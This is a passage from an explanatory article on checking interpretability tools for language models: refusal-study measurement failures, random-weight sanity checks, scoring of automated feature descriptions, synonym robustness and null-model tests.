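The toy model is also linear, so gradients and finite edits always agree, and it can't test how a tool handles saturation. Adding a component that saturates, such as $1 - e^{-5x}$, would make that test possible, but the expected score would then depend on the method. With x moving from 0 to 1, integrated gradients should return 0.993, while a plain gradient at x = 1 should return 0.034. Interpreto has ten attribution methods, so a single list of expected scores can't cover them all.

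### Six measurement failures in one research programme

A tool can copy and compare states correctly and still produce a misleading number. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) describes six such failures from his research on how language models refuse harmful requests and represent moral content. For each, he gives a "tell", a visible sign that the measurement has gone wrong.

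| Failure | Tell | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| In OLMo-3, a test for moral content had no power at the token where the model settles on refusing | Known moral directions scored 0.40–0.47, below the random-direction threshold of 0.557 | Use another position or a different test |
| In Llama 3.1, one channel with 32% of the variance seemed to distort results at that token | The 32% came from other positions | Measure the channel at the position under study |
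| In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, a few huge channels made random directions look like real ones | The random baseline was near its maximum, at 0.92 in one Qwen test | Rescale each channel by its spread |
| In OLMo-3, the estimated contributions of the model's parts added up to 3.05 times the true total | The ratio should have been 1 | Include the missing normalisation and require 0.90–1.10 |
| In GPT-OSS-20B, inserted reasoning seemed able to cause refusals but not to prevent them | The confidence interval had zero width | Vary the strength of the inserted reasoning |
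| A comparison between Llama and OLMo used a layer after Llama's decision was already fixed | The intervention worked in Llama at layers 8 to 14 but not at 16 | Compare at an earlier layer |

The completeness check would have caught the fourth failure, but the seven checks would probably miss the others, in which the code worked but the comparison was unsuitable. In the fourth, the calculation left out a step in which OLMo-3 normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The resulting ratio of 3.05 passed the first test, which required only that the ratio be at least 0.90. Including the step brought the ratio down to 0.9999.

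Inserted reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse all seven harmless requests but did not make it comply with any of the seven harmful ones. Refusal was already at its maximum for the harmful requests before the insertion, and zero out of seven is compatible with a true rate of about 43%. With stronger inserted reasoning, 6 of 10 harmful requests changed. In the layer comparison, the difference between Llama and OLMo was 1.03 at layer 16 but only 0.26 at layer 12.

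Reblitz-Richardson also recommends checking a second outcome that the same patch should affect. In Llama, one patch had erratic effects on refusal but consistent effects on moral judgment. The patch therefore worked, and its effects on refusal were erratic because the model already refused 83% to 100% of the requests.

All six failures come from one research programme and four models, and each appeared in only one or two of the models. The note has no estimate of how many failures went unnoticed. One of its rules, which rejects positions where states vary in too few directions, would have wrongly rejected a decision token in one of the four models. One of Reblitz-Richardson's published papers also contained an error. It reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones, but most of that gap came from the larger size of late-layer states, and correcting for size reduced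 the ratio to about 2. He found the mistake by rereading the results after publication, and he doesn't claim that his checklist would have caught it.

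## Why passing these checks does not show that a method reveals meaning

Suppose a tool passes every check that applies to it. On the Shakespeare passage, its report stays the same at each word before "greatest" and changes at the edited word and at several later ones. It is tempting to conclude that the tool shows how the model understands the passage. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. The tool's report changes only where the model's states change.
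2. The states change because the edit changed the meaning of the text.
3. So the report shows what the text means to the model.

The checks can support the first statement. The second is a guess about the cause, and often wrong, because changing a token changes the hidden states even when the meaning stays the same.

Even if both statements were true, passing these checks wouldn't show that a method reveals meaning. Suppose we consistently scramble the labels a tool gives to states, so that it prints "weather" wherever it used to print "praise". Reports that matched before still match, and reports that differed still differ. The scrambled tool therefore passes the same propagation checks as the original, so we can't use those checks to tell whether either set of labels is right. The measured-effect check compares a score with something outside the tool, but it confirms only the size of an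 effect on the output.

### Three well-behaved reports

A tool can pass without having learned anything about the model. Suppose it multiplies each state by a fixed matrix R of random numbers with 200 rows and reports the 200 results. The reports from the two runs differ by

$$R\tilde h_j^{\ell} - R h_j^{\ell} = R\Delta_j^{\ell},$$

which is zero wherever the states match. If the entries of R are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/200, the length of $R\Delta$ is typically within about 5% of the length of Δ. A heatmap of the reports would look almost the same as a heatmap of the actual differences. Someone could name the 200 numbers after 200 emotions, and the heatmap would seem to show emotions spreading through the passage from "greatest" onwards.

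Prefix invariance holds for random weights, and differences also grow in untrained networks, as Farid's measurements on Pythia showed. A correct tool would therefore report the same kind of pattern in a model that has learned nothing as in a trained one.

In the third case, the tool and the model both work properly, but the edit doesn't change the meaning. Suppose the edit replaces "grey" with "gray", and the tokenizer has a single token for each. Their embeddings differ, so the states differ at the edit position and can differ at every later one. Tracking the difference can also help a model predict later words, because a writer who uses "gray" is more likely to write "color". A tool that reports a change here is correct, but the change is about spelling. The running example is close to this case, since "the greatest writer" and "the best writer" mean nearly the same thing.

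### Comparisons that separate these cases

Each of the following comparisons changes one thing and asks whether the result survives.

| Comparison | If the result stays the same | If the result changes, still open |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, random weights | Training these weights did not produce it | Whether what training added has to do with meaning |
| Random directions in place of the tool's own | The tool's directions are not special | Whether the label on a direction fits |
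| Random edits of the same size | Any edit of that size would do | Which property of the new word matters |
| Rewordings against changes of sense | The tool may be responding only to wording | Whether something that accompanies the sense, such as tone, explains it |

Random directions should be drawn with the same spread as the model's states. Otherwise a few huge channels can distort the baseline, as they did in Reblitz-Richardson's work on Qwen and Llama. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating all the states at random, which needs no retraining of the model. Rotation is useful for testing methods that read individual neurons, but it can't test an ordinary linear probe. A probe retrained on the rotated states, with a penalty that treats all directions alike, learns weights rotated to match and reaches the same accuracy.

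To match the size of a word swap, an experimenter can search the vocabulary for unrelated tokens whose embeddings are about as far from "greatest" as "best" is. Real tokens are better than random vectors here because the model was trained on them. Equal distances at layer 0 don't guarantee equal differences at later layers, so the experimenter should also measure the difference at the layer the tool reads. If the unrelated tokens produce much larger differences there, that alone may explain a larger change in the tool's report.

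Paired edits, one that keeps a sentence's meaning and one that changes it, test most directly whether a tool responds to meaning. In the Shakespeare sentence, "greatest" could be replaced with "best" in one edit and "worst" in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over 200 such sentences the tool's output changes by an average of 0.30 when the meaning is kept and 0.34 when it is changed. Most of the change would then be a response to wording, even if the extra 0.04 is statistically significant. The replacement words in the two kinds of edit should also be about equally common, since rare words may disturb the model's internal states more, whatever they mean.

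### Randomizing image classifiers

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied the comparison with random weights to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones layer by layer, from the output layer down, and compared each new map with the original. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact. The networks included Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller models that classify handwritten digits and clothing.

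They also shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, although it could do no better than guess on new images. A map that explained how images relate to their labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. This method sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network's ReLU units. Its maps barely changed when the weights changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model.

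Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers were given random weights, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when pixels were ranked by signed score, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the image can remain visible in the map even when the gradients change. Anyone judging the maps by eye could have missed the change in scores.

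Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the outcome depends on the task. A digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network that preserves the image well may give the same map. The similarity would then say nothing against the method. They proposed comparing maps over several tasks:

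$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here S is the saliency map for image x, $M_t$ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original test used only the natural task for each set of images.

Yona and Greenfeld added tasks where they knew which part of the image mattered. In one, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to identify which ones. In another, each picture showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the paired pictures it highlighted the correct object.

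This evidence consists of example maps, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds. It does refute the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the model, because a method that ignored the model would give the same map on every task. The 2018 results on ordinary images still stand. Yona and Greenfeld also point out that plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass the revised test, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

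### The same test on text

Results for images may not hold for language models. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues repeated the weight test on a BERT model fine-tuned to classify sentiment. They compared integrated gradients with and without multiplication by the input.

For images, removing the multiplier cut the similarity between the original maps and those made after randomization by about half. For text, the scores changed both with and without the multiplier, and the median cosine similarity between the old and new scores was close to zero. A token's score is a sum over hundreds of embedding entries, where positive and negative contributions can cancel, and an embedding has no outline that could show through. Individual examples varied, and the team checked the averages on only ten of them,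 but the result is a good reason not to reject integrated gradients for text based on how it behaves on photographs.

The weight test is also very easy to pass. A program could seed a random-number generator with the network's weights and print a random score for each token. Any change to the weights would produce completely different scores, so the program would pass even though its scores explain nothing.

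### Readable features in random transformers

The same problem is more serious for feature dictionaries, because their output comes with descriptions in plain English. A language model usually writes these descriptions after reading passages where a feature is active. In a common test called fuzzing, a model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. The description gets a high score if the model judges accurately.

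Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model. The first was the original network before training. The second and third had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix, but the third kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when the token repeated.

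They trained each sparse autoencoder on 100 million tokens and scored 100 of its features. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, random networks scored somewhat worse than trained ones. The pattern was similar when they trained some of the autoencoders on a billion tokens.

A feature in a random network can get a description that sounds meaningful. At layer 20 of a network with random weights and random embeddings, one feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", in a company name and in "Tony Stark". The language model described it as a feature for people or entities with authority over something. Replacing "Stark" with another word would probably switch the feature off at exactly the edited position, so the feature would pass a propagation check.

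The control suggests that this happens because even random embeddings give each token the same vector every time it appears, so a feature can detect the token. The scores disappear when a token's vector is no longer consistent.

Heap and colleagues could separate trained networks from random ones by measuring the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, its entropy is $-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of log 8. Features in random networks tended to have low entropy at every depth. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and a good description score. Entropy alone doesn't measure meaning, because the control's features also had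 high entropy but no description that fitted them.

The result covers one model family. It doesn't show that dictionaries learn nothing from trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that claim. They cite two earlier studies that found a difference between trained and random networks. In one-layer transformers, description scores separated the two, and autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from models with random weights. A good average score in a language model is therefore weak evidence that its features reflect learned concepts, but better measures may provide stronger evidence.

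### Scores that reward the wrong description

Some scoring formulas would be unreliable even with a perfect judge. Each formula compares how active a neuron is on a set of inputs with whether those inputs fit the description. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, ran two tests on 18 of these formulas. The missing-labels test unmarks a random half of the inputs marked as fitting, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test marks more inputs at random until twice as many are marked, which imitates one that is too broad. Either change should lower the score.

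The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Scoring formula | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, half the inputs chosen for high activation | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |

A researcher who reads only a feature's top examples is measuring recall, which here means the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the description. For a feature that responds only to "greatest", the description "an English word" would have perfect recall. It would also look very stable under edits, since it fits equally well after "greatest" is changed to "best".

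Most failures come from rare features. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, doubling the number of marked tokens lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.9999. Five formulas passed both tests: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passed even though it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation, which has nothing to do with whether the description is right.

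### Scoring without the explanation

The examples used for scoring can also give away the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website for feature dictionaries. The site cuts each active example to 17 tokens around the token where the feature is strongest. For 500 random features from GPT-2 small, that token was the middle one in 91.3% of the active examples.

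Chen therefore tried a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and inactive examples, was 0.979. The language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838.

The exact gap is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software. Under a different assumption about where the marks fell in inactive examples, the rule scored 0.880 and was no longer clearly ahead of the language models. A second rule, which used only the number of marks, scored 0.969 without relying on that assumption. The examples therefore contain a shortcut, but the language models may not have used it. The middle-token rule gave the wrong answer in only 16 cases for each model, and the models rarely followed it in those cases.

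A better test replaces each description with one that belongs to another feature. Chen did this with passages cut at random points, asking a commercial model called Jev to predict how active each feature would be on each token. Over 49 features, the correlation with the real activity was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. These descriptions did carry information about when the features would be active. The same shuffling could be used to test verbal descriptions of single states. If a judge matches shuffled descriptions to edits as accurately as it matches real ones, the descriptions contribute nothing to its accuracy.

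### Synonyms that change the features

If a method reveals meaning, its output should stay fairly stable when a sentence is reworded, provided the model also treats the two versions alike. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on sparse autoencoders and transcoders (sparse networks that imitate an MLP's output) across five model families. The mildest edit replaced one word with a synonym from WordNet, a dictionary database, and the strongest had a language model rewrite the sentence.

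For each layer, they compared the 20 most active features before and after the edit. Their measure, the Jaccard index, is the number of features the two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. When one word was replaced with a synonym, the average over layers ranged from 0.37 for GPT-2's autoencoder to 0.79 for its transcoder, so roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed on the list. After a full rewrite, the average ranged from 0.13 to 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 features. The largest falls the paper reports, 73% and 95%, are for the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder.

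These changes could have causes other than a bad dictionary. Ladner and Althoff treat the edits as adversarial attacks, so the edits may have larger effects than a typical synonym would. WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so a synonym for "culture" in the laboratory sense may not fit a sentence about an office. The underlying model also changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym edits, and a faithful dictionary should reflect that.

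The study also has no matching set of edits that change the meaning, so we can't tell whether the features respond more strongly to meaning than to wording. Stability under rewording isn't enough to show this. Ladner and Althoff point out that a dictionary whose features were always active would score a perfect 1 on every rewording, even though those features would carry no information about the text.

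### Testing an explanation against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In a standard analysis, some brain regions seemed to respond, because the researchers deliberately left out the correction for testing thousands of locations at once.

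The proposed test starts with a number T that measures how well an explanation fits the trained model. The researcher then randomizes the model B times, repeats the entire analysis on each version and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random versions with } T \text{ at least as large}}{B + 1}.$$

For paired edits, T could be the average change in the report when the sense changes minus the average change when only the wording changes. If 3 of 99 random networks did at least as well as the trained one, the p-value would be 4/100, or 0.04. With 20 random networks, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if none of them does as well as the trained one.

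In one experiment, the paper applies the test to linear probes that predict whether a film review is positive from the average of BERT's states. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized versions of BERT, although the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. Random layers preserve a lot of information about which words a review contains, and words such as "terrible" may be enough for much of the task.

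For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions. A third experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the states of Pythia-160M. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. After passing through random layers, they explained about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the layers with information already in the embeddings.

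A small p-value means that random weights rarely produce such a good fit. It doesn't mean that the explanation is right, because another may fit just as well. The paper also describes the error of measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, such as reading a concept from the states with a linear probe and reporting that the network computes it. Inferring meaning from propagation is the same kind of error. According to the paper, comparisons with null models such as random networks deal with much of this problem, but not all.

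### What these patterns do support

Propagation can still show whether the states at a position contain information that distinguishes the two prompts. They do if the clean and edited states differ by more than the noise floor, and they do not if the states are identical.

Some patterns also support claims about mechanism. Luick's response peak, for example, supports the claim that later states depend on what followed the same token earlier, regardless of what the tokens mean. Replacing the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" changes the model's answer in a specific and predictable way, which supports a claim about where the model gets the country from.

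The results from random networks may also be real findings. Suppose a state is a combination of a few active features plus a little noise, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon,$$

so the same few features are active, only in new directions. Heap and colleagues offer this as one reason why dictionaries find structure in random transformers. Another possibility is that random networks create sparse structure themselves. Small random MLPs made even some unstructured data easier to describe with a few features, and the experiments don't settle which effect matters more.

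On this view, the dictionary correctly found a "Stark" feature, because the random network did carry a consistent signal for that token through 20 layers. The mistake was to describe that signal as authority. A match with a random network therefore shows that the result didn't require training those layers, but the result can still be correct. In the place-name experiment, the "random" networks even kept trained embeddings that already contained geographical information. The right conclusion there is that the model learned something about geography, but its trained layers added less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

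Some researchers would put less weight on statistical tests. A realist may hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the task is to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that the evidence still has to rule out the other candidates. A pragmatist may care only whether an explanation is useful, such as for finding a model's errors. That goal is reasonable, but a benchmark of usefulness also needs a baseline, since a useless explanation can do well on an easy task. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses for others to test.

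### Evidence for a claim about meaning

Suppose a tool labels one feature, active at "greatest" in the Shakespeare passage, as representing praise. To test this, a researcher should first write down what would happen if the label were right. The feature should stay active if "best" or "finest" replaces "greatest", and weaken if "worst" does. It should also be inactive in "the greatest common divisor", where the same word expresses no praise. The test needs many sentences that were not used to choose or label the feature, and the pattern should be clearly weaker in random networks and for random directions.

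Passing these tests would show that the feature tracks praise, but the model might not use it. The researcher should therefore strengthen or weaken the feature during a run and see whether the continuation becomes more or less admiring. Changes of the same size in random directions should not have that effect. If the text only becomes less fluent, the feature affects the output, but the result doesn't support the label.

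The choice of intervention also affects which explanations can be ruled out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher tests a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it, three circuits fit perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Choosing the simplest one doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple. But if the researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the circuit with only B can't explain. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A.

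Labels can be tested in the same way, on cases where their predictions differ. In an encyclopedia-style passage like the Shakespeare one, admiring sentences are also formal, so a feature for formal English could pass many of the tests for praise. A formal insult and a slangy compliment would distinguish a feature for praise from one for formal English.
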